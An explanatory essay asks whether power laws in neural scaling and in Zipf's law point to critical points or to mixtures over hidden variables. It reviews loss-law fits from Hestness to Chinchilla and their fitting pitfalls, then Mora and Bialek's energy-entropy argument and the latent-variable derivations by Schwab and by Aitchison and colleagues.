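# Do Power Laws in AI Scaling Need a Critical Point, or Do Mixtures of Tasks Explain Them?

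## Which power laws are in dispute, and how well do they hold?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to the resources that went into it. Performance here usually means the loss, the average penalty for the network's predictions on data it did not see in training. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy per token. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.3.

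The resources are parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), training tokens, and compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). Training a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens takes roughly 6ND operations to train.

When researchers increase one of these resources and hold the rest of the training recipe fixed, the loss follows something close to a power law, a relation of the form y = A x^(-a). The exponent a sets how fast y falls, and the coefficient A sets how high the curve lies. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − a log x, a straight line, which is why scaling plots nearly always use two logarithmic axes. A power law has no characteristic scale, because doubling x multiplies y by the same factor, 2^(-a),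 whatever the value of x.

Physicists notice that property because it also appears at critical points. A critical point is a setting at the border between two phases, where fluctuations occur on all scales. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism at a critical temperature of about 770 °C. Well below that temperature, nearly all the atomic magnets in a region point the same way. Well above it, they point more or less at random, and one atom's influence on another falls off exponentially over a typical distance. At the transition there is no typical distance. Aligned patches of every size coexist, and the correlation between two atoms falls off as a power of the distance between them. Reaching the critical point requires tuning the temperature, since a few degrees either way restore the typical distance.

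A power law in a system that nobody tuned seems to need an explanation. The best-known power law in language is Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Some physicists have argued from energy and entropy that Zipf's law is a sign that the system behind the data is near a critical point. The rival explanation requires no tuning. It relies on a latent variable, which is an unobserved quantity that influences what we observe, such as the topic of a text. Averaging over the variable's values gives a mixture of distributions, which can follow a power law even if none of the individual distributions does. Applied to neural networks, the idea is that text draws on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, some constantly and others hardly ever. On this account, a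 network learns them roughly in order of frequency, and the loss falls smoothly because it averages over all of them.

The dispute is whether the power laws of AI scaling point to criticality at all, or whether mixtures of tasks are enough to produce them. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take a third position. They reject what they describe as the mainstream view, that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, and argue that generic features of the network and its training fix the exponents, while the data mostly affect the coefficients. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, likewise report power laws in the loss on synthetic data that contain no power laws.

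### Three curves with one shape

People on all sides of this debate say "power law" about quite different curves, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about another.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law | rank of a word | frequency of the word | near 1 |
| Loss law | parameters, tokens or compute | loss | well below 1 for language, about 0.05 to 0.4 in the main fits |
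| Repeated attempts | number of tries per problem | share of problems solved | no standard value |

Zipf's law is a property of the text alone, while the loss law also depends on the training recipe. Deriving the loss law from Zipf's law requires a theory, because a rank exponent of 1 does not by itself imply a loss exponent of 0.1 or 0.3.

The curve for repeated attempts is measured on a model that has already been trained. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe an experiment by Brown and colleagues that generates k independent solutions to a problem and counts it as solved if any of them is right. Success rises log-linearly with k, with about the same gain for every tenfold increase in attempts. Researchers get a power law by plotting a measure of the shortfall from complete success, since the log-linear curve is not one itself.

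Zipf's law has the strongest statistical support. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 data sets previously thought to follow power laws. Seventeen were consistent with a power law; those that failed included earthquakes, wildfires and the fortunes of the richest Americans. They found the evidence truly convincing only for the word counts in *Moby Dick*, where the fit was excellent and no competing distribution had meaningful support.

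They fitted the number of words that occur x times in the novel, which falls as x^(-1.95). The rank of a word that occurs x times is the number of words that occur at least that often. This number falls as x^(-0.95), so frequency falls with rank with an exponent of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The power law holds only for words that occur about seven times or more, which leaves out most of the novel's 18,855 distinct words. In the web text that Barkeshli and colleagues plotted, single tokens follow Zipf's law, but pairs of neighbouring tokens follow a curve with a bend in it.

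### The loss laws, 2017 to 2026

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) measured how error falls as the training data grow. The team took successively larger portions of a training set and searched at each size for the model that did best on held-out data. The data exponents were about 0.066 for word-level language models, 0.094 for character-level ones, 0.128 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 to 0.35 for image classification. Most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1.

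Architecture hardly changed the exponent. Word-level language models with quite different designs all had exponents within about 1% of 0.066, and the better designs only lowered the whole curve. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports the same for most modelling and optimization techniques in the later literature. This stability is expected if the exponent comes from the data, though a mechanism common to all these networks would also produce it. The choice of error measure changed the exponent considerably. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.31 when an error meant a wrong top guess, and 0.49 when it meant that none of the top five guesses was right.

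Hestness and colleagues also sketched a learning curve with three stretches. The curve starts flat, because the model has too little data to beat guessing. Loss then falls as a power law, and finally levels off towards the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. Text has an irreducible loss because nobody can predict it perfectly; many words could follow "she opened the", for example. In 2017 the last stretch was visible only in toy problems.

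Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. When the other resources were not the bottleneck, the loss fell with exponent 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in compute, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The formulas have no irreducible term, so they imply that the loss eventually approaches zero. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten before then, but saw no sign of this at the upper end of their range.

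DeepMind researchers supplied the missing term. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens and arrived at

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. Here E stands for the entropy of natural text, the penalty that even an ideal predictor would pay. The term with N is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Those two terms together make up the reducible loss.

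Increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold shrinks the parameter term to 21% of its previous value, since 100^(-0.34) is 0.21. Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, the term falls from 0.35 to 0.07. Because E stays constant, the total loss falls only from 2.04 to 1.76, even with unlimited data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in this formula using 240 of the training runs, recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team built on their own advice.) The new fit gave an irreducible loss of 1.82, a parameter exponent of 0.348 and a data exponent of 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02 on both exponents. The parameter exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent rose by more than a quarter. Hoffmann's optimizer had stopped too early, as one of the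 lead authors confirmed, and rounding the data exponent to 0.28 made the published fit worse still. Besiroglu's team estimated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs.

Hoffmann's practical advice has held up better than the constants. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by the same factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed Hoffmann's analysis in several ways and found that the advice held. Much of the disagreement with Kaplan seems to come from how parameters are counted. In two-layer transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.74 when embeddings are excluded, close to Kaplan's 0.73, and to the power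 of roughly 0.5 when they are included.

Work from 2026 has made the exponents even less certain. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's data separately for each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after they dropped two outliers. The error of the fit fell about sixfold, though a fit with so many more free constants was bound to do better. Liu and Gore instead fixed the exponents for both data and model size at one third in advance and let only the coefficients and the irreducible loss vary. They found good agreement with Hoffmann's runs, after excluding those with too little training, and with a second family of models called Farseer. One third is also within two standard errors of both of Besiroglu's exponents. Fits to the same few hundred training runs have thus given data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, but the runs are also compatible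 with exactly one third and may have no single exponent at all. Any test of a theory by its predicted exponent has to allow for this spread, much of which comes from the choice of fit and not from noise in the runs.

### How to misjudge a power law

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, surveys how scaling laws are fitted and warns that the equation, the training set-up and the optimization method can each change the resulting law. Omitting the irreducible loss from the equation distorts the result most. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without it. Leaving it out cut the exponent nearly in half and raised the error of the fit almost tenfold. They estimate that, in practice, this omission can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

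Hoffmann's formula shows why. If data are unlimited, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is 0.34 times the share of the loss that is still reducible. That comes to about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion. A straight line drawn through this range would have an exponent somewhere in between and would probably fit well. Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34 therefore conflict less than they seem to, because 0.076 describes the whole loss and 0.34 describes only the reducible part. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently. A loss curve that follows a power law plus a floor should also look slightly curved on a log-log plot.

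Putting the irreducible loss back means having to estimate it, usually from runs whose loss is still far above it. An error in that estimate distorts the exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the irreducible loss and the shape of the curve amount to one degree of freedom instead of two, so a fitted irreducible loss does not measure the real one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent estimates of a scaling law, each from 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Such laws extrapolated well across one order of magnitude. Further out, the forecasts diverged because they depend mainly on the irreducible loss, and the estimates of it varied wildly.

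Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) demonstrate this problem most thoroughly in *Ambiguous Fits*. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published collections of training runs, including Hoffmann's and those for Meta's Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, these equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Careless optimization explains part of this, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best attainable. But on synthetic data, even two fits within 1% of the optimum differed 75-fold.

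Short ranges make these problems worse. Hoffmann's models span a little over two orders of magnitude in parameters and two in tokens, and many curves look straight over such a range. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), and all three look roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They conclude that a straight line is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. The log-normal is especially hard to rule out, and they could do so for only one of their 24 data sets.

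Their tests do not transfer directly to loss curves, however. They apply to distributions, where each data point is one draw from a population, whereas each point on a loss curve is a complete training run and there may be only a few dozen. Researchers can instead compare how well different formulas fit. Barkeshli and colleagues compared a power law with a floor to an exponential decay with a floor. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against data, and 5 to 100 times smaller for loss against parameters, with one exception. These results rule out the exponential, but that is a weak test of the power law, because an exponential has a definite scale and stops falling soon after it. Comparing the power law with a curve that bends as gently as a log-normal would be a harder test.

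Some loss curves do bend. Hoffmann's team fitted the first, middle and last third of their own compute-loss frontier separately and got different lines, so forecasts from very small models differ from forecasts from larger ones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) includes bends in its formula, which is a chain of straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth joints. Each joint has its own position, sharpness and change of slope. Among the five formulas compared, this one extrapolated best on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image-classification tasks. Many of these tasks measure accuracy on a specific problem, where bends are more common than in the training loss. The result is also weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because every joint adds three constants and, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, enough segments will fit any smooth curve.

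Still, the position of a bend on the horizontal axis sets a scale, and a pure power law has no scale. A bend doesn't favor either explanation, though, because both allow the power law to end. It ends in a finite magnet at its critical temperature when distances reach the size of the magnet, and in a mixture with a finite number of tasks once the network has learned them all.

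## Why was Zipf's law read as a sign of a critical point?

Zipf's law is about counts, and a list of word counts has no temperature that anyone could tune. Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, connected it to critical points by borrowing a formula from the physics of heat. At a fixed temperature, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. A state here is a complete description of the system, such as the direction of every atomic magnet in a piece of iron. Mora and Bialek used the formula in reverse. They started from the probabilities P, which can come from any data, and defined the energy of a state as

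$$E = -\log P$$

with the natural logarithm. A word that makes up 5% of a text has an energy of 3.0, and a word that occurs once in a million words has an energy of 13.8. Energy in this sense is just a measure of rarity. The entropy S(E) is the logarithm of the number of states whose energy is close to E.

### From ranks to a straight line

The rank of a state is the number of states that are at least as probable, which means the number of states with the same energy or less. In a system with many elements, the number of states usually grows exponentially with energy, so nearly all the states below a given energy lie just below it. The logarithm of the rank r is therefore close to S(E). If frequency falls with rank as P = A/r^α, taking logarithms gives E = α log r − log A, and so

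$$S(E) = \frac{E}{\alpha} + \text{constant}$$

For Zipf's law, α is 1 and entropy equals energy up to a constant. As Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014) put it in *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, states that are ten times rarer are ten times more numerous. In a text that follows Zipf's law exactly with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the words ranked 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and 1,001 to 10,000 each make up about 23% of the text as a group.

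The connection to critical points runs through the specific heat, which measures how much a system's energy rises with its temperature. At many critical points it grows without limit as the system gets larger. For a system of n elements, write ε for the energy per element and s(ε) for the entropy per element. At the temperature that corresponds to the actual data, the specific heat is

$$c = \frac{\text{variance of } E}{n} = -\frac{1}{s''(\varepsilon)}$$

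A straight line has no curvature, so s'' is zero and the specific heat is infinite. In a finite system, S = E holds only for the parts of S and E that grow in proportion to n. Smaller terms, such as a multiple of log E, can remain, but their effect on s'' vanishes as n grows. The variance of the energy also implies an infinite specific heat. When S = E, states with higher energy are individually less likely but more numerous, and these two effects cancel, so every energy is equally likely. Energies spread evenly over a range proportional to n have a variance proportional to n², so the variance per element grows with n.

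Any value of α gives a straight line. To show why an exponent of 1 is special, Mora and Bialek introduced a fictitious temperature T by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The real data correspond to T = 1, and changing T turns the exponent α into α/T. If α/T is above 1, the most common states hold most of the probability, however long the list of states is. If it is below 1, the rare states outweigh them. The border between these two phases is at T = α, so the real data sit on it only if α is 1. With an exponent of 1.05, roughly that of *Moby Dick*, the critical temperature would be 1.05, which is 5% above that of the real data.

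### A system away from its critical point

Most systems have a curved S(E). Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and a state is the full record of 1,000 flips. The most probable record is all tails, but its probability is only about 10^(-46). A record with more heads is less probable, but there are more such records, and the two effects balance at about 100 heads. About 97% of the records that occur have between 80 and 120 heads, so their energies are between 281 and 369. The standard deviation of the energy is about 6% of its mean. With 100,000 flips it would be 0.6%, so nearly all the records that occur would have almost the same energy per flip. The specific heat is 0.43 for any number of flips.

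Words behave differently. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, computed the energies of the words in an eight-word phrase about Zipf's law. The energies ranged from 3.8 for "and" to 15.7 for "Zipf's", so the probabilities of these two words differ by about five orders of magnitude.

Zipf's law makes S(E) a straight line, so its curvature is zero at every energy. An ordinary continuous transition, such as the one in iron, requires zero curvature at only one energy. Mora and Bialek therefore took Zipf's law as an especially strong signature of criticality. The difference also means that a system can be critical without following Zipf's law over its whole range. *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) adds that the correspondence between Zipf's law and criticality is less exact in finite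 systems. In the model studied there, the specific heat peaked below the true critical temperature, and the best fit to Zipf's law came at an even lower temperature.

The argument also fits words poorly because its derivation needs a system with many elements, and a word has only a few letters. It fits better where a state combines the activity of dozens of parts, as in the data that prompted it.

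### Neurons, antibodies and starlings

By 2010, biologists could record many parts of a living system at once. Mora and Bialek discussed recordings of 40 ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina, from a salamander. A state was the pattern of which cells fired in a 20-millisecond window. The frequencies of these patterns came closer to Zipf's law as the number of cells increased. The researchers who analysed the recordings also fitted a model from magnetism that reproduces each cell's firing rate and the correlation between each pair of cells. The model's heat capacity peaked near T = 1, and the peak grew sharper with more cells.

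Tkačik and colleagues extended the work to 160 cells and measured S(E) by counting patterns directly. When they extrapolated to an infinite number of cells, S(E) was a line with a slope of 0.974 ± 0.021. The cells had about 17 million available patterns, a hundred times the number of samples, so only the thousand or so most common patterns occurred often enough for a reasonable estimate of their probability. For the rest, the team used fitted models of up to 120 cells, and the line stayed nearly straight over a factor of about 10^10 in probability. The line bent when they made the correlations in the model stronger or weaker.

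The antibody data need less modelling. Researchers sequenced almost all of the antibodies in individual zebrafish and looked at a short, highly variable segment of up to eight amino acids. The frequencies of these segments followed Zipf's law, with little variation from fish to fish. A model that included correlations between nearby amino acids reproduced the law, but one that treated the amino acids as independent did not.

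The evidence for flocks of birds came from correlations between birds, not from Zipf's law, because a flock provides only one arrangement of birds at a time, too little data to estimate the probabilities of states. Researchers measured how each starling's velocity deviated from its flock's average, in flocks of up to 2,700 birds. The distance over which these deviations were correlated grew in proportion to the size of the flock, as it would at a critical point. Mora and Bialek acknowledged that they were combining somewhat different notions of criticality, and called criticality in biology a hypothesis whose most compelling tests were still to come.

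### Why would a system be there?

If these systems really are critical, something must keep them that way, and it may be natural selection. A system near a critical point responds strongly to small disturbances, which could help a flock evade a hawk or an immune system prepare for unfamiliar infections. But this benefit doesn't explain how a system reaches the critical point. Mora and Bialek didn't know how starlings could tune their interactions so precisely. For the retina, Tkačik and colleagues suggested that adaptation to the visual scene tunes the network. This could be tested by changing the scene suddenly, which should push the network away from the critical state before it drifts back.

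Another candidate is self-organized criticality, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987 using a model of a sandpile. Grains fall one at a time, and wherever the pile becomes too steep, grains topple onto neighbouring sites, which may topple in turn. While the pile is shallow, the grains mostly stay where they land and the slope rises. Once it is too steep, avalanches carry sand over the edge and the slope falls. The pile therefore settles, without anyone adjusting it, at a slope where avalanches of all sizes occur. Real piles do this less reliably. Creutz, in *Self-organized criticality*, reports that long-grain rice behaved critically in one experiment, while results with short-grain rice were more ambiguous.

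Avalanches also occur in neural tissue, where one firing cell sets off others. Mora and Bialek analysed a simple model in which each active cell activates two more with probability one half, and otherwise none. That probability puts the model at the border between activity that dies out quickly and activity that can go on forever. Here a critical process does produce Zipf's law, because S(E) = E − (3/2) log E, which is a straight line to leading order. But a self-organizing system needs some feedback to hold it at the border, and Mora and Bialek considered such feedback implausible for antibodies, because the immune system constantly renews its repertoire.

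*On sampling and modeling complex systems* (Marsili, Mastromatteo and Roudi, 2013) and *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (Cubero, Jo and colleagues, 2018) propose an explanation that involves no tuning. They examine how much a set of labelled observations can reveal about the process that produced it. If nothing else is known about the labels, only their frequencies distinguish them. Cubero and colleagues call the entropy of the labels the resolution and the entropy of their frequencies the relevance. If twelve observations fall evenly under four labels, the resolution is 2 bits but the relevance is zero, because all four labels have the same count. If the counts are 6, 3, 2 and 1, resolution and relevance are both 1.73 bits.

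When data are scarce relative to the number of possible labels, the samples with the most relevance for a given resolution follow a power law, in which the number of labels that occur k times falls as k^(-μ-1). Here μ is the number of bits of relevance gained for each bit of resolution given up. Zipf's law corresponds to μ = 1, the point beyond which further simplification loses more bits of resolution than it gains in relevance. Maximizing relevance normally produces a broad range of energies without special tuning, whereas maximizing entropy, as in equilibrium physics, concentrates them in a narrow range.

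Cubero and colleagues also treat such statistics as proof that a representation is efficient, which seems too strong. Mora and Bialek mention the Yule process, in which existing types multiply and new ones appear at random. It also produces Zipf's law, although the resulting states carry no information about their environment. So even if informative labels tend to follow Zipf's law, following it doesn't show that labels are informative.

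### Does the analysis create the critical point?

Mastromatteo and Marsili (2011) questioned the evidence itself in *On the criticality of inferred models*, where they argued that models fitted to data tend to land near critical points whether or not the real system is critical. Near a critical point, a small change in a model's parameters changes its behaviour a great deal, so researchers can distinguish many neighbouring models from a limited sample. Far from a critical point, even large changes make hardly any difference. Most of the models that researchers can distinguish using data therefore lie near critical points. Researchers add to the effect by rarely collecting data on things they believe to be unrelated and by picking time windows in which correlations are visible.

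Mastromatteo and Marsili tested this on a simulated process with 100 channels, in which each event makes further events more likely. The process has no proper phase transition, but with sensible time windows, the magnetic model fitted to it was close to a critical point. Trading records for 100 New York stocks gave a similar result, including a peak in specific heat near T = 1. They concluded that criticality might be "in the eyes of those who are trying to infer" the mechanism.

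Tkačik and colleagues addressed a related worry about overfitting by showing that the peak in the retinal models remained when they used only a tenth of the data. That doesn't fully answer Mastromatteo and Marsili, whose objection also covers the choice of what to measure. In *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations* (2016), Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues then showed how the peak can arise without tuning to a critical point. They simulated 316 retinal cells that responded to images and shared some noise but weren't connected to one another. The standard analysis produced a growing peak that moved towards T = 1, just as in the real retina.

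Much of the peak's growth came from drawing random groups of cells from a single recording. The average correlation between two cells is then the same in large groups as in small ones, so the variance per cell keeps rising with group size. When Nonnenmacher and colleagues enlarged the groups by adding neighbouring cells instead, the rise slowed for natural images and checkerboard patterns. Almost any correlated population would show a growing peak when sampled randomly, so the peak is weak evidence for criticality. This objection is weaker for the antibody counts, which follow Zipf's law without any fitted model.

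A large system that follows Zipf's law has S = E to leading order, but this is a property of its list of probabilities, and many processes can produce the same list. Shuffling all the words of *Moby Dick* would destroy its grammar and every influence of one word on the next, but it wouldn't change the word frequencies, and therefore S(E). The critical point in iron, by contrast, depends on neighbouring atoms influencing one another. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, derived S = E for elements that don't interact and only respond to a shared hidden variable.

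Mora and Bialek's derivation is even harder to apply to loss curves. S(E) describes one distribution, while a loss curve compares many trained networks, and the derivation includes neither network size nor the amount of training data. The closest link is the average energy. If the states are the possible next tokens in each context, their average energy under the true probabilities is the entropy of the text, which is the irreducible loss. The power law describes the loss above that level.

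## How does a hidden variable produce Zipf's law without tuning?

A coin that lands heads one time in ten gives records of 1,000 flips with energies mostly between 281 and 369, a range far too narrow for Zipf's law. Suppose instead that each record comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and is unknown to us. Every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is now equally likely, so a particular record with K heads has a probability of 1/1,001 divided by the number of records with K heads. Its energy (the negative log of its probability) therefore equals the entropy (the log of the number of records with K heads) plus 6.9, whatever K is. The energies now run from 6.9 for all tails to 696 for 500 heads, and the records follow Zipf's law even though no flip influences another and nobody set the coins to a special value.

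### From coins to spins

The even choice of coins makes the sum exact, but the result doesn't depend on it. Schwab and colleagues derived it for almost any broad distribution. Their simplest case has N spins, where a spin σ is anything with two states, +1 and −1, such as a neuron that fires or stays silent. All the spins respond to a hidden field h, which takes a new value for each observation, with probability density q(h). Once h has its value, the spins are independent:

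$$P(\sigma\,|\,h) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{h\sigma_i}}{2\cosh h}$$

At h = 0 each spin is +1 half the time, and at h = 1 it is +1 about 88% of the time. The product depends on the spins only through their mean, m. An observer who can't see h has to average over it:

$$P(\sigma) = \int q(h)\, e^{N[hm - \log(2\cosh h)]}\, dh$$

When N is large, the exponential magnifies small differences in the bracket, so nearly all of the integral comes from a narrow range of h around the point h* where the bracket is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives tanh h* = m. Since tanh h is the average spin that a field h produces, h* is the field that would make the observed mean typical. The saddle-point approximation replaces the integral with the height of this peak, times its width, times q(h*). After taking logarithms, the height contributes a term proportional to N, while the width contributes only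 a multiple of log N and q(h*) a term that doesn't grow at all. To leading order, the energy is

$$E \approx -N[h^*m - \log(2\cosh h^*)] = N\,H(m)$$

$$H(m) = -\frac{1+m}{2}\log\frac{1+m}{2} - \frac{1-m}{2}\log\frac{1-m}{2}$$

H is the binary entropy, which is log 2 when half the spins point each way and zero when they all agree. The entropy S is the logarithm of the number of patterns with the same mean. A pattern with mean m has N(1+m)/2 spins at +1, and there are approximately e^(N H(m)) such patterns. S and E are therefore both approximately N H(m), which gives Zipf's law.

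No tuning is needed because the result doesn't depend on the distribution of the hidden field, q(h). This holds only if q(h) is smooth, is nonzero at h* and doesn't change with N. The approximation also requires N(1 − m²) to be large, so it fails when nearly all the spins point the same way.

Conversely, a large system whose mean m varies widely from one observation to the next must have S close to E, whatever makes the mean vary. The probability of seeing a mean m is roughly e^(S−E), so if S and E differed by an amount proportional to N, one value of m would have nearly all the probability.

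The spins don't have to be identical or independent either. In the general version, the model assigns an observation a probability proportional to exp(−N Σ g_μ O_μ). Each O_μ is a measured average, such as the mean spin, and each g_μ is a parameter like h. If all the parameters vary broadly, energy again equals entropy to leading order. If only some vary, the result still holds as long as the averages paired with those parameters determine the other averages. For example, in a magnet where every spin interacts equally with every other, the interaction energy depends only on the mean spin, so a varying field is enough even if the interaction strength stays fixed.

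Schwab and colleagues checked the approximation on finite systems. For 100 identical spins, they drew h from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 100. Energy matched entropy over a wide range for the two larger values but not for 0.1, where h hardly varies and all patterns are almost equally likely. The approximation fails there because h can be inferred from 100 spins only to within about 1/√100, or 0.1. This is the width of the saddle-point peak, so the distribution of h is no broader than the peak. With 10,000 spins the peak would be ten times narrower, and the same distribution would be broad by comparison.

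When spins are identical, large groups of patterns have the same probability, so the rank plot is a staircase. The team therefore also simulated 200 spins that responded to the hidden variable with different strengths. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 1.012. Adding random interactions between the spins changed the exponent only to 1.011. Both values are close to Zipf's exponent of 1, though the fits cover only one order of magnitude in rank.

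Schwab and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, made while the fly watched a moving stimulus whose velocity was the hidden variable. They cut the recording into 1-millisecond bins and treated 40 consecutive bins as 40 spins. The firing patterns came very close to Zipf's law, even though the neuron has a dead time of about 2 milliseconds after each spike when it can't fire again, a constraint unrelated to the stimulus. A simulated neuron with the same stimulus, average firing rate and dead time also followed the law, without being tuned to a critical point.

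### An even spread of energies

This derivation doesn't cover words, the original example of Zipf's law. A word isn't a long list of components, and the obvious hidden variable, its part of speech, has only a handful of values. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, gave an argument that needs neither. In a narrow band of energies, each state has probability e^(−E), and the number of states in the band is the increase in rank r across it. The probability of the band is the product of the two, so P(E) dE = e^(−E) dr. Summing over all lower energies and taking logarithms gives

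$$\log r(E) = E + \log P_S(E)$$

where P_S is the distribution of energies after some smoothing. If the energies are spread evenly, the last term is constant and Zipf's law holds exactly. Mora and Bialek had already shown that much. The new formula is also exact for uneven distributions, and it shows that they do little damage if the range is wide. Making some energies ten times likelier than others shifts the logarithm of the rank by at most about 2.3. With the swapped coins, 78% of the records have energies in the upper half of the range, but a shift of one or two units is negligible in a range of nearly 700. Words have much less room, since even a short phrase with both common and rare words spans only about 12 units.

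Most simple sources of data resemble the single coin and produce a narrow range of energies. A latent variable can broaden that range by mixing narrow distributions with different means. Random typing is perhaps the simplest example. On a keyboard with four letters and a space bar, all words of the same length are equally probable, so a single length can't produce Zipf's law. Each extra letter makes a given word a fifth as probable but multiplies the number of possible words by four. Mixing the lengths therefore produces a stepped power law with an exponent of log 5/log 4, or about 1.16. With 26 letters the exponent would be 1.01.

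Parts of speech do something similar for real words. In the corpus of spoken Dutch used by Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, five articles make up 6.0% of all words and 91,762 nouns make up 13.1%. A word with the average frequency of an article has an energy of 4.4, and one with the average frequency of a noun has an energy of 13.5. To measure how much such differences matter, Aitchison and colleagues split the variance of the energy into two parts:

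$$\text{Var}(E) = \text{Var}_z\big(\text{mean of } E \text{ given } z\big) + \text{mean}_z\big(\text{variance of } E \text{ given } z\big)$$

Here the latent variable z is the part of speech. In the word counts, differences between the average energies of the parts of speech accounted for 0.58 of the total variance. Individual parts of speech had narrower distributions and, except perhaps for verbs, didn't follow Zipf's law. Verbs range from "is", which fits almost any subject, to "gather", which fits few.

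Aitchison and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that any explanation of Zipf's law for words is wrong if it ignores parts of speech. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* (Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon, 2023) examined what adults say to young children in five languages and found that nouns, verbs and adjectives were each close to Zipfian. The paper fitted a modified law, in which the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/(r + β)^α. The average exponent α was 1.22 for nouns, 1.45 for verbs and 1.5 for adjectives, compared with 1.38 for whole vocabularies across 15 languages. By exponent alone, these parts of speech look about as Zipfian as the whole. But in British English the offset β was 76 for nouns and 19 for all words, so the curve for nouns stays fairly flat over the first few dozen ranks and is further from Zipf's law there than the curve for all words.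 There were too few prepositions to tell whether they follow the law.

Lestrade found that parts of speech provide much of the range in word frequency, but that the mixture also needs variation within each one. When he drew words at random from each Dutch word class in proportion to the class's frequency, the classes formed separate bands that didn't line up. He then let words differ in how specific they are, because "thing" applies to far more objects than "submarine". The combined model came close to Zipf's law, and with the class sizes of the Dutch and English corpora it also reproduced the corpora's departures from the law.

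Deriving Zipf's law from a mechanism is only weak evidence that the mechanism produces it. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) lists more than a dozen ways to derive the law, from random typing to efficient communication, and argues that each theory needs independent support for its assumptions. The latent-variable account can be tested on data in which the proposed hidden variable has a single value. If that variable is responsible for the law, the law should weaken or vanish in those data.

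Recordings from the retina pass this test. Aitchison and colleagues recorded 30 ganglion cells from mice during flashes of light. Most cells fired rapidly just after a flash and then slowed down together. The patterns combined across time followed Zipf's law, but those from any one 100-millisecond window followed it much less closely. In the 2014 version of the paper, the time since the flash explained 0.67 of the energy variance. The team needed more data than it had recorded, so it drew a million patterns from a model fitted to the recordings. This is a weakness because the model treats the cells as independent once the time is known, so the plots can't show any effect of interactions between them.

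Segment length, the hidden variable that the team proposed for antibodies, fails the test. In 2014 they predicted that antibody segments of a fixed length wouldn't follow Zipf's law, because they expected the law to come from mixing short segments with long ones. When they analysed data from 14 zebrafish two years later, the law held at every length, and length explained less than half of the energy variance in 12 of the fish. They now point to a model of random growth and decay. Another latent variable could still explain the law, but nobody can test this until someone specifies the variable.

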